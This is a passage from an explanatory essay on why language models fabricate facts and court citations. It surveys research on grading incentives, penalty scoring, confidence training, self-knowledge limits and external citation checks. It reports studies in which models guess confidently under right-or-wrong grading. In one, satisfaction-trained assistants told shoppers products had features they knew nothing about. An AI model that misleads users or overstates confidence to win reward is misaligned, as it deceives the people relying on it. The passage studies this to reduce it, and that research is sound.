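where sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. So the simple "at least 20%" is a statement about very large data sets. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model with a δ of zero that memorises everything it has seen, guesses at the rest, and makes errors at close to the singleton rate. Nobody could therefore raise the floor by much.

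Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training data would not solve the problem. A base model learns from such examples how often people decline a question, which has little to do with whether the model itself has the answer. If people decline 10% of birthday questions, a calibrated base model will also decline 10%, and will guess the other 90% of the time when it doesn't have the birthday.

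*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the 2023 theory, notes that the original framework treats the training documents as its only standard of truth. By this standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. A misconception that the documents repeat counts as a fact. This is reasonable for a theory of fabrication, but it leaves out errors that models copy from those documents.

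### Where invented court cases fit

The singleton argument explains false birthdays better than false citations, since most publications are mentioned more than once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw "no statistical reason" for pretraining to produce false references. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to poor models, meaning that either the type of model cannot represent the facts well or training has not fitted it well enough.

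Their simplest example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in the same two words. If half the sentences begin with "She", the model will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. Modern models can make similar errors when counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few multi-letter tokens and miscounts the Ds, while DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out in a written chain of reasoning before it answers and counts them correctly. A better model can therefore avoid this kind of error without abstaining. Nobody has shown that the same is true of case citations, the main example here, so the theorem does not settle what causes those errors.

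Some requests for a citation may also have no true answer. Kalai and Vempala give the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no factual continuation. Good training text seldom contains a sentence that starts like this and then admits ignorance, so a model is likely to continue with a list of names. Similarly, when a lawyer asks for cases that support a weak argument, the model is likely to list some even if no real cases support it.

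### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach the model to stop at that point, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns zero, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q. Even the invented *Hallworth* citation, with about a one in 50,000 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

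Grading affects models indirectly, because developers use scores to choose training data, methods and the version they release. It also affects them directly, through the reward used in training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that much of today's post-training is reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, where the reward usually takes only two values, one for right and one for wrong.

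In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Eight came from two well-known leaderboards, and the others were SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, on which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that fails to help with the problem scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so a made-up answer may still outscore an honest refusal.

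Ten benchmarks are a small sample, though Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. Some lesser-known tests accept "I don't know", and the newer AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracts points for wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error separately, but calibration error does not measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have none.

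In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The bottom row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |

The older o4-mini ranks two percentage points above gpt-5-thinking-mini when only correct answers count, although it is wrong almost three times as often. If even a twentieth of a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the order would reverse, with gpt-5-thinking-mini scoring 20.7 points per hundred questions and o4-mini 20.3.

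The comparison shows how the scoring works, but it is not a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in more than their readiness to guess. It is also some evidence against the strongest version of the incentive argument. The main leaderboards gave no credit for declining to answer, yet OpenAI produced a model that declines half the questions, so leaderboards evidently do not determine everything a developer does. And more than half of the answers the cautious model did give were still wrong.

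### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to existing benchmark questions. It tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

The size of the penalty makes t the break-even point. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

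q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, the result is positive only when q is greater than t. When q is less than t, the model does better by abstaining.

With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 paper has the right figure.) A model that is 60% sure of an answer would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by giving it, so it should abstain and score zero. Under ordinary grading, the same answer would average +0.6. At 80% confidence, an answer would average +0.2 even with the penalty. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. A lawyer who wanted 99% of citations to be real would need a penalty of 99.

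Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once had them. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this change, not just specialist hallucination tests. If the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses often will rank first when the penalty is low, and one that often declines to answer will rank first when it is high. Developers can then dispute which penalty is fair. If the penalty is stated, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold t set by that penalty. They call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing a model's accuracy at several thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence figure.

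They acknowledge that the proposal has limits. Users rarely state a threshold, and some errors do much more harm than others (an invented weight limit for a lift matters more than an invented expansion of an acronym). Scoring every response as right, wrong or "I don't know" doesn't suit a biography with one false claim among fifty true ones, and it leaves no room for an answer like "I would guess June". Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

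### Frontier models that knew the penalty

For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice, then gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains if it doesn't.

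When no penalty was mentioned, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% and Grok's from 49% to 36%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. The safeguard also did better with a stated penalty of zero, but that result is weaker evidence because the researchers tested a different version. The instructions in that condition forbid abstaining, so the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

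Under a penalty of 1, stating the penalty in the question raised all four models' scores, even without the safeguard. Grok's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models adjusted far too little. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

The experiment shows that different scoring would favour a different method, but not that developers would choose that method or that a model trained under the new scoring would fabricate less.

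### Training a model on the penalty

Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, ran the more direct test. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with the wording and penalty that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, choosing a new threshold at random for each problem. The method failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. It declined too many questions even at a threshold of zero, where it should always have answered, and it was often less accurate than a model trained the ordinary way.

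Training was more successful when the model stated a confidence, p, along with its answer, and a separate rule withheld answers with confidence below the threshold. Averaging the penalty scheme over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q, so the model earns the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. On SimpleQA, which was far from its training material, the small model matched the calibration error of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro despite knowing far fewer of the answers. This supports the point in OpenAI's summary that recognising the limits of one's knowledge can take less ability than extending them.

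In October 2026 another team led from ByteDance explained why the direct approach had failed in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). A standard step in the training algorithm had erased the penalty. The algorithm samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and the other four abstain. At a threshold of 0.5, the wrong answers earn −1 and the abstentions 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. At a threshold of 0.9, the wrong answers earn −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are again −1 and +1, and the larger penalty makes no difference to training. The threshold affected the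 adjusted rewards only in groups that contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. That left very large penalties at high thresholds, which made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at those thresholds. This does not move the break-even point, because every reward at a given threshold is multiplied by the same positive number. With these changes, a single four-billion-parameter model responded to the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% on average across eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% that the prompt demanded at the highest threshold. The result is good evidence against some researchers' argument that a single model lacks the capacity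 to serve every threshold.

### When confidence is a poor guide

The derivation of the threshold rule assumes that the model has a usable estimate of q. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence will abstain on everything if told to answer only above 75%, which stops it fabricating but makes it useless. Suppose instead that the model can partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Of 100 answers, it gives 50 a confidence of 80%, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 40%, and 20 of those are right. At the same threshold it gives only the first 50 answers, so it withholds 20 right answers and still makes 10 errors. With one point for each right answer and a penalty of three for each error, it scores 40 − 3 × 10 = 10 points. With perfect discrimination it would score 60. The penalty determines the threshold, but the number of right answers the model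 withholds at that threshold depends on how well it can tell them from wrong ones.

High-confidence errors are a further difficulty, because the expected reward at that confidence favours answering. *CalibraRL* (2026) examined a model that answers from retrieved documents and found many wrong answers with confidence above 0.8, all of which would pass a threshold of 0.75. The same model replied "I don't know" to some questions that it answered correctly on most of its other attempts. Repeated penalties during training might correct these misjudgements if something inside the model distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

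The results of He and colleagues suggest that this depends on the type of question. Their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, met its accuracy targets on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, while a model trained the ordinary way fell short by an average of 22 percentage points. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, their model missed its targets by an average of 36.8 points, against 37.2 for the ordinary model. It scored better than the ordinary model because it answered less often, but its answers were hardly more reliable, and abstaining on every question would have earned a higher score.

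He and colleagues attribute the difference to missing knowledge. On factual questions, they say, the model mostly lacks the answer, so a confidence threshold has few correct answers to separate from wrong ones. But a model should abstain when it lacks the answer, and one that could detect this would have declined nearly all of these questions. The training material was mathematics problems and questions from a set called HotpotQA, which may have been too unlike SimpleQA for the skill to carry over. Both models were also small, and the larger one got only 8% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions right when forced to answer.

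## The view that models cannot tell well enough which answers are wrong

The weak result that He and colleagues got on factual questions is roughly what Yona and colleagues would have predicted. They doubt that models can tell their errors from their correct answers well enough for any penalty to make them decline the questions they would get wrong. They think models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and hardly at all by getting better at recognising where their knowledge ends.

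The argument covers short questions with clear answers, put to a model that has no search tool. It focuses on obscure subjects, such as which American television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. A little-cited appeals decision is another example.

### The evidence for a gap

Part of the evidence is a chart of frontier models' results on SimpleQA Verified, the test on which He and colleagues' model did badly. Most of the models declined few questions and made many errors. Those that declined often were more reliable when they did answer, but they gave fewer right answers overall, and no model did well on both measures. The cautious models are the stronger evidence, because a model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would lose few right answers by declining. But models also differ in how much they know, so a cautious model may give fewer right answers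 partly because it knows less. The chart also shows models at only one moment, so it can't establish where earlier gains came from.

Measured AUROC values are more direct evidence. Yona and colleagues collected values from earlier work and found that most fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79, near the middle of that range. Savage and colleagues measured at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and Kang and colleagues measured 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when it wrote biographies, the task most like recalling obscure facts. Both models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

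A training experiment by Joglekar and colleagues is probably the best evidence against the view that incentives alone explain fabrication. They taught models to "confess" their own misbehaviour. The training worked for intentional violations of safety rules but did not carry over to hallucinations. If models fabricated only because nobody rewarded them for admitting doubt, a reward for confessing should have led them to confess fabrications too. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model cannot report an error that it does not represent internally, though the failure of one method does not prove this.

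Some of their other evidence fits either view. For example, longer reasoning often makes models hallucinate more and abstain less, but this could equally be because training rewards a model for finishing with an answer. They also cite proofs that no computable model can learn every truth. Those proofs limit what a model can answer correctly, but a model could still decline to answer.

### The cost in right answers

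Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to show what is lost when a model has limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They drew a confidence score for each answer, using one distribution for right answers and a lower, overlapping one for wrong answers, to imitate published results from real models. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that any remaining loss would come from the overlap alone. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers then raised the cut-off below which the model declines to answer and counted the answers that remained.

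Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. On 1,000 questions, the model would start with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. To withhold 200 of the wrong answers, it would also have to withhold 390 of the right ones, leaving 360 right answers. The next table adds the paper's figures for how many right answers would be lost if the model could better separate right answers from wrong ones, converted to the same 1,000 questions.

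| AUROC | Right answers lost | Right answers kept | Wrong answers left | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 390 | 360 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 210 | about 540 | 50 | about 8% |
| 0.95 | fewer than 38 | more than 712 | 50 | under 7% |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declined. Of the 410 answers it still gives in the first row, 50 are wrong, which is 12%. A lawyer cares about the 12%, because a declined question puts nothing false into a brief. Under the simulation's distributions, lowering that figure to 5% would leave roughly 20 right answers and one wrong one out of 1,000 questions. The exact size of that estimate means little, because it depends heavily on the very highest scores in an invented distribution. But for someone who cannot check the answers, the 52% loss is, if anything, too low.

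Whether abstaining is worth the loss of correct answers depends on how much harm an error does. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, a model that answers all 1,000 questions earns 750 − 3 × 250 = 0 points. If it abstains often enough to leave only 50 errors, it earns 360 − 3 × 50 = 210. With a penalty of one point, answering everything earns 500 and abstaining earns only 310. Abstention can therefore be useful even when a model has limited ability to tell which of its answers are wrong, but it loses enough correct answers that a developer whose users mostly want answers will avoid it. Yona and colleagues say that developers generally do avoid it.

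They also warn that a developer can report fewer hallucinations just by making the model decline more questions. The model then makes fewer errors but also withholds more right answers, and it is no better at telling which of its answers are wrong. If it did get better at this, it would give more right answers at the same error rate.

### Faithful uncertainty

Their remedy, faithful uncertainty, avoids this loss. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it can't express doubt, it must either state the 40 errors as fact along with the correct answers, or decline to answer and withhold the 60 correct ones. With faithful uncertainty, it gives all 100 answers but words them as doubtful, so the 40 errors don't count as hallucinations under the narrower definition.

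Measuring this takes two numbers for each claim. The first is intrinsic confidence, the share of repeated attempts that do not contradict the claim. The second is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of its wording alone. (In practice another language model estimates it.) The score for a response is

faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

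If a researcher asks for the invented *Hallworth* citation 20 more times and 19 of the responses give a different volume or page, its intrinsic confidence is 0.05. If the model states the citation flatly, with a decisiveness of, say, 0.95, the answer scores 0.10 for faithfulness. If the model instead writes "I vaguely recall a case like this, but the citation is probably wrong", decisiveness might fall to 0.10, and the faithfulness score would rise to 0.95.

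A model that was confident about nearly everything could score well by never hedging. Researchers therefore give equal weight to each level of confidence when they average scores over a test. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, as does any model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. Yona and colleagues found that current leading models score between 0.5 and 0.7.

They consider this goal easier than eliminating errors because everything it requires is inside the model. A model's parameters may not contain enough information to determine whether volume 431 is correct, but to match its words to its own confidence, the model only has to detect that its probability is spread over many volumes. A researcher can check the result by repeating the question, without knowing the right answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*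 (2026) makes the same distinction between faithful wording and ordinary calibration, which judges confidence against facts outside the model.

However, there may be no single internal confidence for a model's wording to match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) estimated confidence in three ways for seven models that reason at length before answering, and whether the same text counted as faithful depended on the estimate used. Prompts designed to make wording more faithful also failed to carry over to these models. Repeated sampling is a reasonable way to define confidence, but a model writing one answer has not seen the other 19 and would have to predict them. These problems do not make faithful wording impossible, but it would take more than the simple read-out that the argument about internal information suggests.

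Confident errors remain even if the method works perfectly. If a model gives the same wrong volume number on every attempt, its intrinsic confidence is 1.0, and stating the number flatly is faithful to that confidence. Popular misconceptions are errors of the same kind. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes, and the only remedy they offer is to give the model more knowledge.

Faithful wording also makes it no easier to separate the 390 right answers from wrong ones with similar confidence. The reader has to decide what to do with the mixture. This helps a lawyer with a case database, because the hedges show which citations to look up first. A reader with no way of checking is left with the model's trade-off, and must either ignore the doubtful answers or accept some false ones.

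Training a model to say when it is unsure is also difficult. Examples that teach it to write "I am not sure" have to be attached to particular questions, but what the model is unsure of changes during training. An example that was accurate when written may later teach the model to express doubt about a fact it has since learned. A model could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Its answers would look suitably modest, but the hedges would depend on the question rather than on what the model had retained.

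### Decisive answers and better probes

Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. They reply that their proposal applies to factual questions, not creative work, and that a hedge can mark a single doubtful date or line of code. This is a fair answer to the complaint about tiresome hedging, but it does less to address the commercial worry that developers train models on people's approval, and people may approve of confidence whether or not it is justified.

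*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this worry is serious. It describes an experiment in a simulated shop, where an assistant helped people choose products, and compares small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In some conversations the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted. In these cases, one model claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% of the time afterwards. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The models were small, the shop was artificial, and the training was cruder than a large developer would use, but it plainly pushed the models towards unjustified confidence. A developer who wants faithful wording will probably have to reward it directly.

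The other main objection is that models already represent the truth internally, and researchers just need better probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Yona and colleagues reply that this assumes models have a general representation of truth that covers all kinds of obscure facts, and that probes that work on one kind of question tend to fail on others. They add that, as of May 2026, no reported method had come near an AUROC of 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge.

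That last point has weakened. In August, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reported simple probes that scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on three benchmarks, with models from three families. The researchers picked the best layer of the network for each model and benchmark, which inflates the scores a little. Taken at face value, though, the scores imply that filtering out wrong answers would remove almost no right ones.

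The difficulty is in getting such scores on other questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used a set of paired questions about scientists, which models often get wrong even when they can supply each of the relevant facts separately. Three detectors that read the model's internal state scored only 0.57 to 0.66. One of the three, SAPLMA, also appeared in the August comparison, where it had scored 0.90 to 0.93 on a Llama model. On the scientist questions, again with a Llama model, it scored 0.66. (A checker with access to the scientists' full profiles scored 0.99, but it had the answers in front of it.)

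Detectors are similarly uneven in broader tests. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), a probe that combined two internal signals scored from 0.65 to 0.89, depending on the model and the data. *OpenHalDet* (2026) compared detectors across many kinds of task. On the small model Qwen3-8B, the model's stated confidence, used as a detector, scored about 0.60 on average, and a stronger detector called PRISM averaged 0.69. PRISM scored 0.88 on trivia questions but only 0.52 on programming, barely better than chance.

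This view describes current probes fairly well, but it gives weaker support for thinking that better ones are out of reach. A probe that works on some kinds of question is already useful if its owner knows which kinds. But a lawyer asking about spoiled cargo can't easily tell whether her question resembles the benchmark on which the probe scored 0.95 or the one on which it scored 0.57.

### One scale of difficulty for twenty models

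A probe examines the inside of the network, but most users have only the model's statements about itself. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) examined whether these self-reports concern the particular model at all. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.) A model might decline a question because of a gap in its own knowledge, or because the question resembles those that language models in general get wrong. Either would produce some correct warnings, so the two are hard to distinguish by testing one model at a time.

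They therefore put the same questions to 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge, academic subjects, legal reasoning, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming, and each had 421 to 1,000 questions. Before attempting a question, each model had to state, yes or no, whether it could answer it. The researchers then compared these predictions with the results.

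They first looked at how the models disagreed. Suppose one model says yes to 80 questions out of 100 and another says yes to 40. If both are responding to the same impression of difficulty, nearly all of the second model's 40 will be among the first model's 80, so when they disagree, it will almost always be the first that says yes. The second will often say yes where the first says no if each is responding to gaps in its own knowledge. On the general-knowledge questions, the disagreements mostly ran one way. A single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the underlying variation in confidence, and the models differed mainly in where on that scale they switched from yes to no. The pattern was weaker for academic and legal questions, and it broke down for mathematics and programming, where the statistical method's assumptions failed.

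The shared scale matched the models' actual results only loosely. On the general-knowledge questions, those results also followed a single scale, which accounted for about 68% of the variation, presumably because the models learned from much the same text. The correlation between the two scales was 0.59 across all the questions and fell to 0.23 once Moran and Whiting removed those on which nearly all the models agreed. The models could recognise the very easy and the hopeless questions but were much worse at judging the ones in between. On legal reasoning, the correlation was about 0.04 even before any questions were removed.

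The most direct test, by Moran and Whiting, compared models in pairs to see whether a model that predicts it can answer a question does better on it than one that predicts it can't. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship), the average for general knowledge was 0.037. Even that small relationship disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy. It seems to have come from pairing weak models with strong ones. A weak model that predicts failure on every question, and does fail, will appear to assess itself well beside a strong one, even if it can't tell one question from another. Moran and Whiting summarize the result by saying that Claude's self-assessment is as likely to describe Gemini's performance as its own.

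One set of mathematics problems looked like an exception because the signal persisted between equally accurate models. It came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it had gone. This is a good way to find out, and it may be all that matters to a user, but it doesn't help with citing a court case, because reasoning can't produce a volume number that the model never retained.

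Moran and Whiting also asked one or two representative models per benchmark the same yes-or-no question 20 times, and used the share of yeses as a finer measure of confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own share of yeses did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group average and 0.62 for the model's own share of yeses. In the seventh, the two measures were practically equal.

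The yes-or-no format limits what these results can prove. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 55% sure may both say yes, so the format hides differences in confidence that might show whether a model knows its own particular gaps. The general-knowledge questions came from a reading test with the passages removed, which must have left some of them ambiguous or unanswerable for everyone and made the models look more alike. The models also judged only whether they could answer a question, not whether an answer they had just given was right. A model could be poor at predicting whether it can answer and still have an internal signal about whether its answer is right.

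Some evidence suggests that models don't use all the information they have about which answers are wrong. A simple classifier, which mostly counted things like hedging words and sentence length in the question and in the model's written reasoning about its confidence, beat the model's own judgement on three of the six benchmarks. On legal reasoning, Gemini Flash's own judgement scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and the classifier scored 0.79. Part of that came from the wording of the questions, which was enough on its own to score 0.66. The rest came from the model's written reasoning, which contained information that its final judgement didn't reflect. This counts against the strongest form of the view, in which the information is missing. It also makes the shortcut that worries Yona and colleagues seem quite likely, because hedging whenever a question looks hard is much the same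 as what these 20 models already do.

### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that systems like ChatGPT produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They reason that a language model is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth, and if it has something like intentions, they are directed at sounding like a person.

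"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues against the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a process that normally perceives the world has failed. The model produces a false citation exactly as it produces a true one, so if the false one is bullshit, the true one is too. On this view, a model neither knows the *Brown* citation nor fails to know the *Hallworth* one. It produces likely text in both cases, and the text for *Brown* happens to be true.

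The description of the process is accurate, and it usefully corrects the idea that a model consults its memory and misreads it. But the model's internal state can still differ between true and false answers. If that state were unrelated to whether the answers were true, every measure of discrimination would be about 0.5. Values of 0.70 to 0.85 are well above that, though too low for a lawyer to rely on. Whether to call this difference "knowledge" depends on how the word is defined.

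Liang and colleagues measured models' indifference to truth. They treated the probability a model assigns to a statement in a multiple-choice question as its internal belief, and compared this with what the model then claims. Their index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. It is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs and near 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception therefore scores low, as does a consistent liar, because its claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs.

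In the simulated shop, training for user satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. The model's claims became less connected to its beliefs, while the beliefs themselves apparently stayed about as accurate as before. If indifference to truth were built into text prediction, it should not have depended so much on later training. A defender of the original claim could answer that the index compares two outputs of the same text predictor, and that a correlation between them falls far short of caring about truth. That seems right, but models still differ in how closely their claims match their beliefs, and applying Frankfurt's term to all of them equally would hide that difference.

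Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that models can bullshit but do not have to. To avoid attributing attitudes to a machine, Fisher asks only whether anything assesses the content for truth before the user sees it. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, press photographers and a good-natured smile. A month later, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no known record of such an incident. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but further training to decline such questions, or chance, would explain the change equally well.

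Fisher's test is easy to pass because the process only has to take some account of truth, even if the check is unreliable and the sources are poor. A chatbot that looked up *Varghese* on an error-prone website, found it listed there and cited it would no longer be bullshitting, but the lawyer would still have a fake case in his brief.

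## The view that checking must come from outside the model

A judge can check a doubtful brief by looking up its citations, without knowing whether a chatbot is indifferent to truth or how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who looks up the citation that the *Mata* brief gave for *Varghese* finds *J.D. v. Azar* instead, so the citation is wrong.

The best argument for checking from outside is that a lookup does not share the model's errors. The publishers of the *Federal Reporter* compiled it without reference to anything ChatGPT wrote, so agreement between the two is evidence in a way that ChatGPT's own assurance about *Varghese* was not. A lookup also catches errors that the other two views do not address. If a model gives the same wrong volume number on every attempt, its answers show no uncertainty and a penalty for wrong answers won't make it abstain,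 but the database entry will still show that the number is wrong.

Looking up citations in a database can remove wrong ones without losing right ones. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model had to withhold 390 of its 750 right answers to remove 200 of its 250 wrong ones. If those answers were citations, a lookup in a complete and accurate database would remove all 250 wrong ones and keep all 750 right ones. A company that sells a drafting tool can have the software delete or mark any citation without a matching record before the user sees it. The company needs no access to the model's internal state and can keep the same check when it changes models.

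This argument is strongest when the question is whether a case exists. But a lawyer who cites a case also vouches for any words quoted from it and for what the court decided, and those are harder to look up.

### Existence, quotation and support

To check that a case exists, a program has to compare the name as well as the number. Six of the invented citations in *Mata* pointed to pages of real decisions, so a program that checked only whether the volume and page exist would have accepted *Varghese*. Comparing names and numbers takes little judgement because both are short strings in a rigid format.

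The mistakes come mainly from the database. A decision may be missing because it is new or unpublished, which is how Schwartz explained away his failed search. A database can also contain a fake case. After Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as an example, UNC Law Library recounts, Westlaw and Lexis both included its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real decision with the same citation.

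Checking a quotation requires the full text of the opinion and a decision about what counts as exact. Lawyers are allowed to put a changed capital letter in brackets or replace words with an ellipsis, so a program that requires identical characters will flag many acceptable quotations. A looser program may miss a changed word. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a test of automatic checkers that used a real quotation reworded without changing its meaning. The court had written that a dispute "falls within those carve-outs", and the altered version said that it "resides within those exclusions".

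Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, describes a real filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quoted two sentences about a lawyer's duty to supervise that do not appear in the opinion. The sentences fit the general principles of the *Zubulake* decisions, so a lawyer who knew those decisions might well have accepted them. A text search of the opinion would have shown that they were missing.

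A checker cannot tell whether a case supports a claim by matching strings. The checker has to find what the court decided, separate it from what the parties argued, make sure that no later court has overruled it, and then compare it with the sentence in the brief. Legal argument often works by analogy, so a case can support a claim without stating it. Other cases discuss the same doctrine in the same vocabulary but give the claim no support. Specialists do not always agree. When three legal analysts judged ten citations from each of Verma's two collections, they were unanimous on nine in one and eight in the other.

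### The duty of the person who signs

Courts have mostly put the duty to check on whoever signs the filing. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) took effect on 1 June and lets lawyers and parties use AI without disclosing it. Individual courts may adopt a model rule under which anyone who used AI certifies, by signing, that they have reviewed the filing and that it contains nothing fabricated. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026), an advisory committee preferred this to mandatory disclosure because a signature already implied such a certification. Disclosure would also be a weak safeguard, since a judge would learn only that AI was involved, which is true of many accurate briefs.

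Florida's rule followed two weeks later and applies whether or not the filer used AI. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, everyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". An older clause, on having good grounds for the filing, covers only what the signer knows and believes. The new clause has no such limit, so on its wording a signer who sincerely believed a fake case was real would still have made a false representation.

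Connecticut's rule, also from June, extends to evidence produced by AI. Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that violators risk sanctions that could end their case. In November the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026) reported that Pennsylvania was considering a similar requirement.

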